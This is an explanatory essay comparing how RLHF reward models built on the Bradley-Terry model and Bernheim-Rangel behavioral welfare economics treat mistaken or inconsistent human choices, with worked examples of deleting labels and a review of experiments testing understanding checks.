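# Filtering mistaken human feedback in reward learning, compared with excluding mistaken choices in welfare economics

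## What do reward learning and welfare economics each infer from a choice?

Reward learning, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains an AI system on human judgments when nobody can write down the objective as a formula. People compare pairs of the system's outputs and pick the better one. A statistical model learns from these choices to score outputs, and further training pushes the system toward outputs that score well. Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude came to depend on this method, as Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) recount in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*.

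Behavioral welfare economics studies what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. Economists have traditionally inferred welfare from choice. If Norma takes the salad when she could have had the sandwich, they conclude that she is better off with the salad. Behavioral research made this inference harder by showing that the same person may choose differently from the same options depending on their order, the default, or an arbitrary number the person has just seen.

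An analyst in either field can remove such a conflict by excluding one of the choices. The exclusion has different effects because the two fields infer different things from a choice. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, attributes part of this difference to economists belonging to an "inference culture", which aims to understand the world, and reinforcement learning researchers to a "control culture", which aims to act in it. A developer needs a numerical score for every output because the training algorithm maximizes that score, while an economist can stop at a partial answer.

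### From comparisons to scores

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual pipeline. Developers start with a language model already tuned on example answers, give it a prompt, and sample two responses. A labeler, a person who compares or rates outputs so that a system can learn from the judgments, picks one of the two, and the record of that choice is a preference label. The developers use these labels to train a reward model, which is typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. They then adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores from the reward model.

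Between the labels and the scores stands an assumption about how people choose, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952. Write $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a labeler prefers A to B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

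The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero between the scores gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives A a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 percent. Economists know the same formula as the binary logit. To fit the scores, developers minimize the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(w_k) - r(l_k)\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of labels, $w_k$ is the response that the labeler chose in comparison $k$, and $l_k$ is the one she rejected. Each term is the penalty for one label. It is close to zero when the model gave a high probability to the pick that the labeler made, and it grows without bound as that probability falls toward zero. The scores with the smallest total penalty are the ones under which the observed labels were most probable.

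Adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the labels give information only about differences between scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that each label moves the scores during training in proportion to $1 - \sigma(\text{gap})$, where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. This matters when deleting labels, because a label that contradicts the model moves the scores much more than one the model already predicts with confidence.

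The model described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) assumes that each item has a latent strength and that the preferences people express are a noisy reflection of it. The score is the logarithm of that strength. When a labeler contradicts herself, the model treats the contradiction as noise, not as a change in strength. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further assumptions, including that preferences are transitive, that a single number summarizes them, and that no effects of the particular labeler carry over from one comparison to the next. It adds that practice often violates these assumptions. The formula does not record who judged, when, or which response was on the left. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats the model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, useful because it yields a simple loss.

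### Menus, frames and the unambiguous choice relation

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed a way of judging welfare from choices that does not require the choices to be consistent. Their unit of evidence is a choice situation, which consists of a menu $X$ and a frame $f$. The menu is the set of options open to the person. The frame is a condition that may affect what she picks but does not affect the value of what she gets. Bernheim and Rangel call it an ancillary condition. The choice mapping $C(X, f)$ gives the option or options she would choose from $X$ under $f$.

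Deciding whether a condition is part of the option or the frame takes some judgment. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether the condition still applies when somebody else makes the decision. A planner who must give a person a red or a green car can sensibly ask which she would choose, because the color is part of the option and stays the same whoever decides. The hour at which she would have chosen is part of the frame, because it no longer applies when the planner decides. By that test, a labeler's tiredness is also part of the frame, because it doesn't carry over to the user who later reads the response.

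In a 2016 paper Bernheim arranged the analysis in two steps. In the first, the economist identifies the choices that merit deference, which together form the welfare-relevant domain. In the second, she ranks options using only the choices in that domain, by means of the unambiguous choice relation, written $P^*$:

$$x \, P^* \, y \quad \text{if and only if no } (X, f) \text{ in the domain has } x \in X \text{ and } y \in C(X, f).$$

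$x$ ranks above $y$ when the person never chooses $y$ with $x$ on the menu. If she sometimes chooses $x$ and sometimes $y$ when both are on the menu, neither ranks above the other, and the economist reports the comparison as ambiguous.

Bernheim defends this strictness by showing that $P^*$ is the only welfare criterion that meets three requirements. First, the criterion should contain no cycles. Second, it should rank $x$ above $y$ whenever the person never chooses $y$ with $x$ available. Third, if she chooses an option from some menu within the domain, it should not rank another option on that menu higher, because the economist should already have excluded any choice he could show to be a mistake in the first step. The second requirement means that any candidate must include every ranking in $P^*$. The third rules out further rankings, because wherever $P^*$ does not rank $x$ above $y$,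 the person chose $y$ at least once when $x$ was available.

The proof that there are no cycles is just as short. Suppose $A$ ranked above $B$, $B$ above $C$, and $C$ above $A$. A person offered all three must choose one, but the ranking implies that she never chooses $A$ when $C$ is available, $B$ when $A$ is, or $C$ when $B$ is. The proof requires the three-option menu to be in the domain. Bernheim and Rangel point out that choices between pairs alone can produce a cycle. This restriction matters for reward learning, where labelers mostly see two responses at a time. If each pair in such a cycle has one label, the Bradley–Terry fit assigns the three responses equal scores, which hides the conflict.

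The ranking can also include dollar amounts. In Bernheim's example, a man with two football tickets would sell them for as little as $50 under some frames but demands as much as $60 under others. The economist concludes only that using the tickets is worth between $50 and $60 to him. If evidence discredits the frames that produce the low prices, the range narrows.

This tolerance reflects a different view of what choices reveal. Wang and colleagues assume, as most of their field does, that human choice is a noisy representation of underlying truths. Bernheim doubts that such truths exist. On his account, people weigh the many sides of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and the weights may depend on the circumstances. Two conflicting choices can then both be sound judgments, because there is no hidden ranking for either to distort.

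### Ten comparisons of one pair

Suppose a labeler compares responses A and B ten times over a long shift. She picks A the first nine times and B the tenth time, at the end of the shift. For now, we can treat her picks as the kind of choices economists study.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, let $g = r(A) - r(B)$. The probability of the ten labels is $\sigma(g)^9\,(1-\sigma(g))$, and it reaches its maximum where $\sigma(g) = 0.9$, that is, at

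$$g = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = \ln 9 \approx 2.2.$$

The fit settles at a gap of 2.2 because the upward and downward pulls on the gap are equal there. Each of the nine labels for A pulls it up with a force of 0.1, or 0.9 in all, and the single label for B pulls it down with a force of 0.9.

The unambiguous choice relation ranks one response above another only if the labeler never picks the second when the first is available. She picks A over B when fresh and B over A when tired, so the relation ranks neither above the other, even though she picked A nine times.

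Suppose the tenth label, the only choice of B, is deleted. The economist's relation then ranks A above B, because every remaining choice from the pair is a choice of A. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of the nine remaining labels is $\sigma(g)^9$, which rises with the gap $g$ and never reaches a maximum. The average penalty per label is 0.105 at a gap of 2.2, 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. Deleting the label therefore removes an ambiguity from the economist's method, but in the developer's method it moves the fitted probability of choosing A from 90 percent toward 100 percent.

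Statisticians have long known about the runaway fit. Butler and Whelan (2004), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, analyze the data patterns under which estimated probabilities reach 0 or 1 and finite scores need not exist. Ford published a condition in 1957, restated in *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023), that rules out a runaway fit. However one splits the items into two groups, some item in the second group must have beaten some item in the first at least once. In the example, the data meet this condition only because the tired labeler picked B.

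One remedy is to add information that the labels do not contain. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) describes a prior on the scores that amounts to giving each item two fictitious contests against an average opponent, one won and one lost. Applied to the example, the prior keeps every gap finite, though the deletion still moves the gap a long way:

| Labels kept | Bradley–Terry gap | Gap with the fictitious contests | Unambiguous choice relation |
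|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 2.20 | 1.80 | No ranking |
| The nine for A | Grows without limit | 2.67 | A above B |
| The tenth only | Falls without limit | −1.06 | B above A |

In practice, one network scores all responses to all prompts, and training stops after a limited number of steps, so the gap ends up large but finite. Developers also soften labels on purpose. In label smoothing, which Wang and colleagues apply to noisy preference data, the loss gives a small weight $\alpha$ to the rejected response in each label. For a pair with unanimous labels, the best fit is then $\sigma(g) = 1 - \alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the gap is $\ln 9$ again, so a developer who discards the tired pick and then smooths by ten percent in effect restores exactly the dissent she removed. She also adds the same dissent to every other pair, including those on which labelers never disagreed.

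The size of the reward gap $g$ between answers A and B matters because the last stage of the pipeline trains the language model on the reward. Wang and colleagues give the usual objective as the reward score minus a penalty, with weight $\eta$, for drifting away from the starting model. A language model that maximized this objective exactly would multiply its initial odds of giving A over B by $e^{g/\eta}$. With $\eta = 1$, a gap of 2.2 multiplies the odds by about 9 and a gap of 5 by about 148. Training never reaches the exact maximum, but a larger gap still pushes the model further toward A, so the choice of which labels to keep affects how often the finished system gives each answer.

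### Why exclusion tempts

The gain in rankings from deleting the tenth choice follows from a general rule observed by Bernheim and Rangel: as the domain shrinks, the unambiguous choice relation can only become finer. Deleting choices can therefore add rankings but cannot remove them, because if a person never chooses $y$ with $x$ available across a large set of situations, she never does so in any part of that set.

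The rule requires that the domain still contain a choice between the two options. If all ten comparisons are removed, the labeler never chooses B when A is available and never chooses A when B is available, so the definition would rank each above the other. Bernheim and Rangel rule this out by assuming that every finite menu appears in the domain under at least one frame. Under that assumption, removing comparisons cannot reverse an existing ranking.

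Bradley–Terry scores do not follow this rule. Dropping a label for B widens the gap in favor of A, while dropping one of the nine labels for A narrows it from $\ln 9$ to $\ln 8$, about 2.1. The model also cannot leave a pair unranked. If the labeler had chosen each response five times, the model would give them equal scores, as it would if she were indifferent between them.

Excluding a choice leaves the economist with at least as many conclusions as before, and often more, so she always has a reason to exclude. This should worry her, because her conclusions can depend on which choices she excludes. In the last column of the table, excluding one choice puts A on top, and excluding the other nine puts B on top. The choices alone don't show which exclusion is right. Bernheim and Rangel illustrate this with a person who prefers $x$ to $y$ when the moment arrives but $y$ to $x$ the day before.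 Some economists would exclude the choice made in the moment as a lapse of self-control. Others would exclude the earlier one, because they think people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them.

Bernheim and Rangel consider a rule under which the economist follows what a person ordinarily chooses and disregards rare exceptions, and they find two faults in it. First, frequency has no single meaning, because one can add variations of a frame at will. Second, people may decide best in a rare frame, for instance if they usually misunderstand the options unless somebody presents them in a particular way.

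Both faults also apply to the labeler, and the first directly affects the Bradley–Terry score, which is calculated from choice frequencies. Suppose she always picks A when fresh and B when tired. If a developer schedules nine comparisons when she is fresh and one when she is tired, A scores 2.2 higher than B. With five of each, the scores are equal, and with one fresh and nine tired, B scores 2.2 higher. The score therefore depends partly on the work schedule, even though the labeler is the same in all three cases and the economist infers no ranking in any of them.

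The second fault is harder to detect from the labels alone. She might have quickly picked A nine times because of its confident tone, and read to the end only the tenth time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of a similar problem, in which a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

A dataset with only one label per pair has the same problem. The choice mapping is meant to cover what a person would choose under each frame in the domain, including frames in which nobody has observed her, and one choice of A is weak evidence that she would never choose B. Naively applying the unambiguous choice relation to these labels would rank every pair, because no two labels conflict.

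Any case for exclusion therefore has to come from outside the choices themselves. Bernheim allows any justification that rests on evidence, provided the economist states it openly, and he chiefly has in mind evidence that the chooser misunderstood her options. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) raises the question of whether AI developers' "corrections" to human feedback might remove valuable information, and whether someone could use them to get rid of feedback that is merely inconvenient. The long shift is a reason to look harder at the tenth comparison, because tired people do misread things. But tiredness alone does not show that this labeler misread either response, and a developer who deletes her pick on that ground without checking is assuming that she did.

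## When does welfare economics allow a choice to be discarded?

To justify deleting the tired labeler's pick, a developer would have to show that it was a mistake. Many economists define a mistake as a choice that goes against the person's true preferences. Bernheim objects that this definition is circular, because economists also infer true preferences from the choices that were not mistakes. Suppose Norma orders a sandwich on Monday and a salad on Tuesday. An economist could cite Tuesday's order as proof that she truly prefers salad and ordered the sandwich by mistake, but could just as easily cite Monday's order as proof of the opposite.

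A detailed model of how people decide does not remove the circularity. Bernheim imagines two economists who agree on a formula for someone's choices. Every option has two scores, $s$ and $u$, and the person takes the option with the highest $s$ among those whose $u$ exceeds a threshold. One economist reads $u$ as the benefit of an option and $s$ as how much it catches the eye, so the person settles for the most eye-catching option that is good enough. The other reads $s$ as the benefit and $u$ as how much the option catches the eye, so the person takes the best of the options she notices. The economists predict the same choices but disagree about what is good for her. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, call this problem the circularity trap and conclude that economists generally need evidence from outside the choices to escape it.

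### Bernheim's definition of a mistake

Bernheim starts by separating direct judgments, which concern outcomes a person cares about for their own sake, from indirect judgments, which concern things that lead to those outcomes. In his example, Norma can take one of two closed boxes. There are apples in the red box and pears in the yellow one. She looked inside both some time ago but now misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears, so she picks the yellow box. Her ranking of the fruit is sound, but her judgment of the boxes is faulty because she is wrong about what the yellow one contains.

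Bernheim argues that economists should defer to people's direct judgments, and to indirect judgments that rest on a correct understanding, because a person's life is her own and nobody else can observe how it feels to her. An analyst who prefers pears to apples merely disagrees with Norma, so he has no objective ground for discarding her choice. He also can't discard a choice by calling it obviously stupid, because that label is neither objective nor general enough to serve as a rule.

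Bernheim's definition of a mistake has two requirements. The first, characterization failure, is that the person misunderstood what the options were, or what they led to, given the information available to her. The second, a reversal, is that she would have picked another option on the menu in a setting without that misunderstanding. If Norma would take the red box after looking inside both, her choice of the yellow box was a mistake, and a planner acting for her should pick the red one.

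Characterization failure alone does not prove a mistake, because a person can make the right decision for the wrong reason. If Norma liked pears better than apples, she would still want the yellow box after looking inside. A reversal alone doesn't prove a mistake either. Bernheim and Taubinsky mention studies in which the weather when people made a choice affected decisions with no immediate consequences. They know of no objective reason to say that rain biases people and sunshine does not, or the reverse.

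They also set out the possible objections to a choice in a short formula. Suppose a person tries to solve

$$\max_{x \in X} \; u(g(x)),$$

where $X$ is the set of actions open to her, $g$ gives the outcome of each action, and $u$ expresses her judgment of outcomes. She may be wrong about $X$, wrong about $g$, or unable to find the maximum, or the analyst may object to $u$ itself. Characterization failure covers errors about $X$ and $g$. Choice-based welfare analysis rejects objections to $u$. Failures to find the maximum could count as mistakes in principle, but an analyst can rarely detect one without assuming that he knows $u$. A person who breaks her diet at lunch may have failed to pursue her aim, or she may have a different aim at lunchtime.

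Under this definition, the economist needs to know only that Norma forgot the pears and would have picked the red box had she remembered. He does not need to know that she expected bananas.

The ten comparisons of responses A and B meet only half of the definition because they contain a reversal but no evidence that the labeler misread anything, whether fresh or tired. A developer could say which picks were mistakes only if the labeler had misread something in one state but not the other.

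### Evidence of misunderstanding

The simplest evidence of characterization failure is a wrong answer to a factual question. Before Norma picks a box, the economist can ask her what each one contains. Her remarks after opening the yellow box may also help. If she says only that she wishes she had picked the red one, she may have understood her options and changed her mind since, so discarding the choice for that reason arbitrarily favors her later view over her earlier one. If she says that she had forgotten the pears and expected bananas, she has identified the error.

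Factual questions can reveal a mistake even when nobody knows the right choice. Bernheim imagines that Norma has just taken a physics test and would pay $60 for a security that pays $100 if she passes. Nobody knows her chance of passing, and she may value money more if she fails, so the price alone does not show whether she lacks confidence. An economist asks what share of her past science tests she passed. She says 70 percent, but the correct figure is 90 percent. After he corrects her, she offers $80. If further questions uncover no other error, he keeps the $80 choice and discards the $60 one. If she had turned down the security at $70, her faulty memory would have cost her $10.

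An economist can also test whether someone understands a principle that the choice requires. Suppose Norman can buy either of two assets. One grows $10 at 6 percent interest a day, compounded for 15 days, and the other pays $24 after 15 days. Since $10 \times 1.06^{15} \approx 23.97$, the two are practically identical, and only the frame differs. If Norman would pay at most $14 for the first and $20 for the second, he may have misunderstood compound interest, or the two descriptions may have led him to think about the money differently. A test of compound interest helps to decide between these explanations. If he fails it, the economist can discard his choices about the compounding asset and keep those about the plain one. Judged by the remaining choices, Norman may pass up as much as $6 in value when offered the compounding asset.

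Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi used pairs of this kind to evaluate a course in financial education. The course substantially improved people's understanding of compound interest, and they reported using what they had learned. Their valuations of the compounding assets also moved in the expected direction. But the course did not raise their welfare overall, because their behavior responded only to its motivational parts and they raised their valuations indiscriminately. An economist therefore can't assume that people's choices after a lesson are free of mistakes.

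Studies of attention and memory can supply evidence about a whole class of choices. People tend to pick options near the top of a list. If eye-tracking showed that they barely looked at the lower items, and a quiz with payment for right answers showed that they could not recall them, an economist would have grounds to discard choices from long lists. Bernheim and Rangel also use evidence from neuroscience. They argue that repeated drug use disrupts the brain system that links cues to rewards, so that it exaggerates the reward when a cue is present. They would therefore judge an addict's welfare from choices made away from those cues. In their simplest case, a person chooses $x$ when somebody describes the options aloud and $y$ when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, making the writing hard to read, Bernheim and Rangel would be inclined to respect the choice of $x$.

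Bernheim considers an American pedestrian in London who looks left, sees nothing, and steps in front of a bus coming from the right. Most people would readily call this a mistake, but Bernheim wants a justification that doesn't assume the pedestrian's objectives. Evidence of characterization failure includes the direction the man looked, research on people's reliance on habit, and a statement such as "I thought it was safe to cross." Evidence of a reversal comes from what the man says he would have done had he noticed the traffic, and from what he does at similar crossings when he looks both ways.

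### The dispute over sales tax

Bernheim applies this standard to a 2009 study by Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft, which found that shoppers buy less when the price tag includes sales tax than when the store adds the tax at the register. The shopper pays the same amount either way, so the tag is a frame. The study's welfare analysis assumes that the mistakes occur when the tag leaves out the tax.

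Bernheim considers the approach legitimate but says that Chetty, Looney and Kroft assert the characterization failure without proving it. If each shopper had one fixed set of preferences, at least one of two conflicting choices would have to be a mistake, probably the one made with the less informative tag. But the two tags might lead her to weigh the same facts differently. A shopper who has to think about giving money to the government may pay more attention to what else she could buy with it. In that case neither choice is a mistake. He adds that their own survey of shoppers leaving the store found that the shoppers knew about the taxes.

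This criticism is right that the study lacks proof, but the survey weakens the study less than Bernheim suggests. A shopper may know about the tax when asked and still leave it out when she compares prices at the shelf. Bernheim accepts that evidence of such a lapse would justify excluding her choice. Researchers could look for it by asking shoppers, with the item in their hands, how much they are about to pay. A shopper who gives the price on the tag has misunderstood her options, but one who gives the full amount may still have overlooked the tax earlier, because the question could have reminded her.

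Later evidence gives Chetty, Looney and Kroft some support. Bernheim and Taubinsky argue that people may fail to apply a principle they know when their tastes also affect the choice. They cite a study by Taubinsky and Rees-Jones, which found that many consumers react too little to sales taxes even though they can calculate the full price correctly. Poor arithmetic is therefore unlikely to explain the weak reaction, but the study does not directly show what shoppers believed when they chose.

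Bernheim's earlier work with Rangel was also more lenient. They proposed treating some choices as "provisionally suspect" without hard evidence, if reasonable people would agree that the conditions hinder understanding. A price tag that leaves out the tax seems to qualify. By that standard, Chetty, Looney and Kroft could exclude purchases made under such tags, provided they also reported whether their conclusions change when those purchases are included.

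### Rules that skip the question of understanding

An economist could avoid these inquiries if a general rule identified which choices to keep. Bernheim and Rangel examined several such rules, including what they call the preponderance criterion, which follows what a person ordinarily chooses. In a debate about self-control, that rule can support either side.

The person whose choice reverses when the moment arrives might give up a larger, later reward for a smaller, immediate one. She favors waiting on every earlier date, so counting dates supports patience. But if most of the decisions she actually faces arise when the smaller reward is immediately available, counting those decisions could support impatience.

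The objection that people may choose best in a rare frame also applies to a statistical version of the rule discussed by Bernheim and Taubinsky. An economist using this version assumes that choices cluster around the preferred option and treats outliers as probable errors. The Bradley–Terry model treats the less common choice between two options in much the same way.

Another rule keeps the choices that fit together and drops isolated anomalies. It is hard to decide how many choices must fit together, because any single choice is consistent with itself. A rule that favors simple decisions, such as single choices between two options, is more intuitive, since people may understand simple problems better. But choices between pairs can form a cycle, so this rule does not always produce a usable ranking.

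Bernheim and Rangel argue that letting the person decide which of her own choices should count does not solve the problem either, because that decision is just another choice in another frame. In the self-control case, she would have to decide in advance whether her advance choice or her choice on the spot should prevail, but whether to trust decisions made in advance is the point in dispute. Asking her whether that decision should count would require a further choice, and so on without end.

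Such a choice can also introduce new errors. Bernheim and Taubinsky imagine that Norma can take a test of 100 questions in either history or biology and earns $1 for each right answer. She would get 80 right in history and 85 in biology, so switching to biology is worth $5 to her. If she believes she would get 70 and 95, she will pay up to $25 to switch. People can misjudge their own competence even when they understand the questions.

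### Dominated choices, disowned violations and experts

Some economists look for choices that no sensible aim could justify. Bernheim and Taubinsky describe a large American firm where most employees chose a dominated health plan, one that was worse than another plan whatever happened to the employee. The plans differed only in premiums and in how they shared costs. The low-deductible plans often charged so much more in premiums that an employee would have paid more in total even in a year of high medical bills. The economist has to assume only that the employees prefer more money to less and would have chosen differently if they had noticed the comparison. He doesn't have to find out what they misunderstood.

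This test is strict, but it works only where a problem has one right answer, and most real choices also depend on taste. Bernheim and Taubinsky warn that people may be more prone to misunderstanding when their tastes are involved, because the problem then looks less like a textbook exercise. Someone who avoids dominated plans may therefore still misjudge a choice between two plans that each have advantages.

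Other economists look for violations of the axioms of rational choice, the consistency conditions of standard theory. A violation shows that something is wrong only if people have stable preferences, and it does not show which of the conflicting choices was the mistake. The test also misses consistent errors. If Norman prefers oranges to bananas and bananas to apples, but always mistakes apples for oranges, he will choose apples over bananas every time without violating an axiom.

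In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let people judge whether their own choices were mistakes. In a laboratory experiment, they gave subjects an incentive to report which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy. One example is independence, the requirement that mixing the same third lottery into two others in the same proportion should not change which of the two a person prefers. The subjects then chose between lotteries, and their choices could conflict with the axioms they had endorsed. When a conflict arose, Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed it out and let the subject reconsider both the axiom and the choices.

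Most subjects wanted to follow the axioms. According to the online appendix, 60 percent selected all six, while 64.5 percent selected none of the control rules, so most people were not endorsing whatever they saw. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) reports that among Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects whose answers conflicted, 47 percent changed the lottery choice to fit the axiom and 13 percent gave up the axiom, which leaves 40 percent who did neither.

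These numbers support a more modest conclusion than the one in the 2019 draft of Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices are Mistakes*. The draft said that most of the violations in their sample were mistakes, whereas the published abstract says that many individuals want to follow the axioms and revise their choices. Older evidence was even less favorable to the view that violations are mistakes. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky found that people went on violating axioms even after reading arguments for them. Varaine and coauthors have replicated Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment with attention to differences between axioms, since people may consider it a mistake to violate one axiom but stand by violating another.

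It is also hard to tell whether people revise a choice because they think it was mistaken or because they feel pressed to. Bernheim and Taubinsky note that asking people to reconsider an inconsistency may push them to resolve it, even where both choices were legitimate. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that such experiments involve some "education" or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck reduced this pressure by letting subjects drop the axiom instead of changing their choices, and some did. People who stand by a violation may have a good reason for it. According to *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, for example, inconsistent choices can be a useful hedge for someone who dislikes unknown odds. Even a choice that someone revises meets Bernheim's definition of a mistake only in part, because the revision shows that she changed her mind but not what,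 if anything, she had misunderstood.

An economist might instead use experts' choices as a benchmark, inferring sensible investments from the choices of financial professionals or sensible medical decisions from those of doctors. This works only if the experts share the tastes of the people being studied and have no biases of their own. Bernheim and Taubinsky suggest, for instance, that medical training may encourage hypochondria. Agreement among doctors would not remove that worry, because they all had the training. Bernheim and Rangel turn to other people's choices in extreme cases, such as dementia, where most of a person's own decisions are suspect. Even then, they would use the choices of people who resemble that person in other respects, including how they respond to particular outcomes.

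### Running the analysis more than once

When the evidence leaves room for doubt, Bernheim advises economists to repeat the analysis under different views of which choices count. For example, suppose a shopper will buy an item if the price tag reads $10.00 or less, whether or not that price includes an 8 percent sales tax. She will pay up to $10.80 in total when the store adds the tax at the register, but only up to $10.00 when the tag includes it. She buys the item for a total of $10.80.

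| Choices that count | What the item is worth to her | Her loss from buying it |
|---|---|---|
| Only those with tax on the tag | $10.00 | $0.80 |
| Only those with tax added at the register | $10.80 | None |
| Both | $10.00 to $10.80 | Between nothing and $0.80 |

An economist who reports only the first row builds his view of the tax into the result. If he reports all three rows, a reader who doubts that shoppers overlook the tax can see how much the result depends on that assumption and what evidence would narrow the range.

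Sometimes the choice of domain hardly matters. Bernheim describes a study of the default contribution rates that employers set for retirement plans. Workers tend to stay with the default, as if opting out were extremely costly for them. Most behavioral explanations imply that this cost would look very small in some other frame. Still, the best default varied surprisingly little with the choice of frame, because the analysis subtracts the cost of opting out only for workers who opt out. These are mostly workers who act as if the cost were low, so counting it in full or discounting it heavily makes little difference.

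At the opposite extreme, the ranking of A and B depends entirely on which of the ten comparisons count. A developer can look for such cases by training one reward model with the suspect labels and another without them, then finding the prompts on which the two models rank the responses differently.

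## How accurate are the economists' tests for mistaken choices?

Training a reward model with and without the suspect labels shows how much excluding them matters, but not whether it is justified. To find that out, a researcher needs choices whose right answers she knows, so she can count how often a test for mistakes is wrong. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) built such choices in *When Are Decisions Improvable?* and used them to evaluate three tests, in seven experiments with more than 4,000 subjects and 74,000 decisions.

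The leading test is the understanding check, a factual question of the kind that could reveal Norma's error about the boxes. The economist excludes the choices of people who answer wrongly. A confidence test asks people how sure they are of a choice, and the economist excludes the choices they doubt. A parallel-task test is used when a pattern of behavior might be either a taste or an error. The economist builds a similar task that has an objectively right answer, and if the same pattern leads people to wrong answers there, he treats it as an error in the original task too.

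The paper uses the term "improvable choices" rather than "mistakes". A choice is improvable if someone with the same information and aims, but perfect reasoning, would have chosen differently. A shopper may not be making a mistake when she uses a rule of thumb to save effort, even though a perfect reasoner could choose better for her.

Confidence tests and parallel tasks appealed to economists because understanding checks can only reveal errors about facts that the economist thought to ask about, and a person may know all the facts and still compare the options badly.

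### Why wrong exclusions count as worse than missed mistakes

Bernheim and colleagues consider wrongly excluding a sound choice worse than missing a mistake, because economists use these tests only to remove choices. A choice that passes an understanding check may still be a mistake of some other kind, and a different test may catch it later. But no later test restores a sound choice that an earlier one removed.

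Suppose an economist excludes any choice flagged by either of two tests. Each test misses half of the mistakes and wrongly flags a tenth of the sound choices, and their errors are independent. Together they miss only a quarter of the mistakes, but they exclude 19 percent of the sound choices. Adding tests therefore catches more mistakes but also excludes more sound choices. Bernheim and colleagues also give a political reason for caution. Governments use findings of mistakes to overrule what people freely chose, and under classical liberalism that requires strong proof.

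The unambiguous choice relation gives economists another reason to be careful about excluding choices. Keeping a mistaken choice only leaves options unranked, but excluding a sound one may produce a ranking that the person's judgments don't support.

Bradley–Terry scores do not have this asymmetry. Suppose a labeler picks response A five times and response B five times. If two of her picks of B were mistakes and the developer keeps them, the fitted gap is 0 when it should have been $\ln(5/3)$, about 0.51. If none of the picks were mistakes and the developer drops two picks of B, the gap is 0.51 when it should have been 0. The two errors are equally large, so a developer who wants to follow the economists' priority has to rely on the economists' other reasons for it.

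### The lotteries and their risk-free twins

In the main experiment, 999 people recruited online each made 20 choices between two bags of colored tickets. Half of the possible tasks involved risk. For example, one bag paid $23 for certain, while the other had an 80 percent chance of paying $30 and otherwise paid nothing, for an average of $24. A companion task raised the certain payment to $25. The certain payment was a dollar below the average in half of the risky tasks and a dollar above it in the other half, so someone who cared only about averages would take it exactly half the time.

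Another version of each task divided the chances of winning by five, so the choice was between a 20 percent chance of $23 and a 16 percent chance of $30. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, this change should not affect which option a person prefers.

Most people don't behave this way. Subjects who described the options before choosing took the certain payment in 74 percent of choices. When the chances were divided by five, the share choosing the safer option fell by 15 percentage points. Economists call the first pattern small-stakes risk aversion and the second the common ratio effect. It is still an open question whether these patterns reflect tastes or errors, so they are a good trial for the three tests.

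Every lottery task had a risk-free version, in which all the tickets in a bag paid the same amount. The second bag in the example then paid "0.8 × $30", or $24. Subjects only had to work out which of two fixed sums was larger, so Bernheim and colleagues knew the right answer.

### Understanding checks

Two thirds of the subjects filled in a table for each option immediately before choosing, giving the chance of drawing each color and what it would pay. The table stayed on the screen while they chose. Any error in a table counted as a failed check. Out of every 1,000 choices in the risk-free tasks, the results were:

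| | Right choice | Wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Table correct | 745 | 27 |
| Table with an error | 149 | 79 |

Subjects chose correctly 97 percent of the time after a correct table and 65 percent of the time after a wrong one. The check missed 27 of the 106 wrong choices, about 25 percent, and flagged 149 of the 894 right ones, about 17 percent. Excluding every flagged choice would have removed 149 right choices along with 79 wrong ones.

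Bernheim and colleagues prioritize avoiding wrong exclusions, but the 17 percent does not trouble them. They think a person who misunderstands an essential feature of the task can choose correctly only by luck, so her choice doesn't show what she wants even when it happens to be right. This rule is looser than Bernheim's earlier definition of a mistake, which also required evidence that the person would otherwise have chosen differently.

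These subjects chose the larger sum more than half the time, so luck alone does not explain their choices. Some of them must have misread the task in ways that still led them to the larger sum. The table could also flag subjects for errors about facts they did not need. For example, a subject might get the chance of drawing a purple ticket wrong, but that error does not affect the choice if every ticket pays $24.

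Bernheim and colleagues are more worried about the 25 percent. The risk-free tasks were an easy case for the check, since anyone who had filled in both tables correctly only had to pick the larger number. They suspect that many who picked the smaller number distrusted their own arithmetic. When only one option required a calculation, subjects who chose wrongly after filling in the table correctly picked the option that didn't require one 68 percent of the time. When both options required a calculation, the corresponding share was 57 percent, which was not clearly different from half.

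A later experiment with 375 subjects tested this explanation by moving the formula from one option to the other. When the second option paid more, subjects chose it 93 percent of the time if only the first option required calculation, 87 percent if both did, and 84 percent if only the second did. When the first option paid more, moving the formula made almost no difference. This suggests that distrust of arithmetic is only a modest part of the explanation.

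A longer questionnaire might catch more errors, but it would also wrongly flag more people. For example, some people don't care about the average payment of a lottery. An economist who asks everyone to state it will record a misunderstanding in people who never needed to know it.

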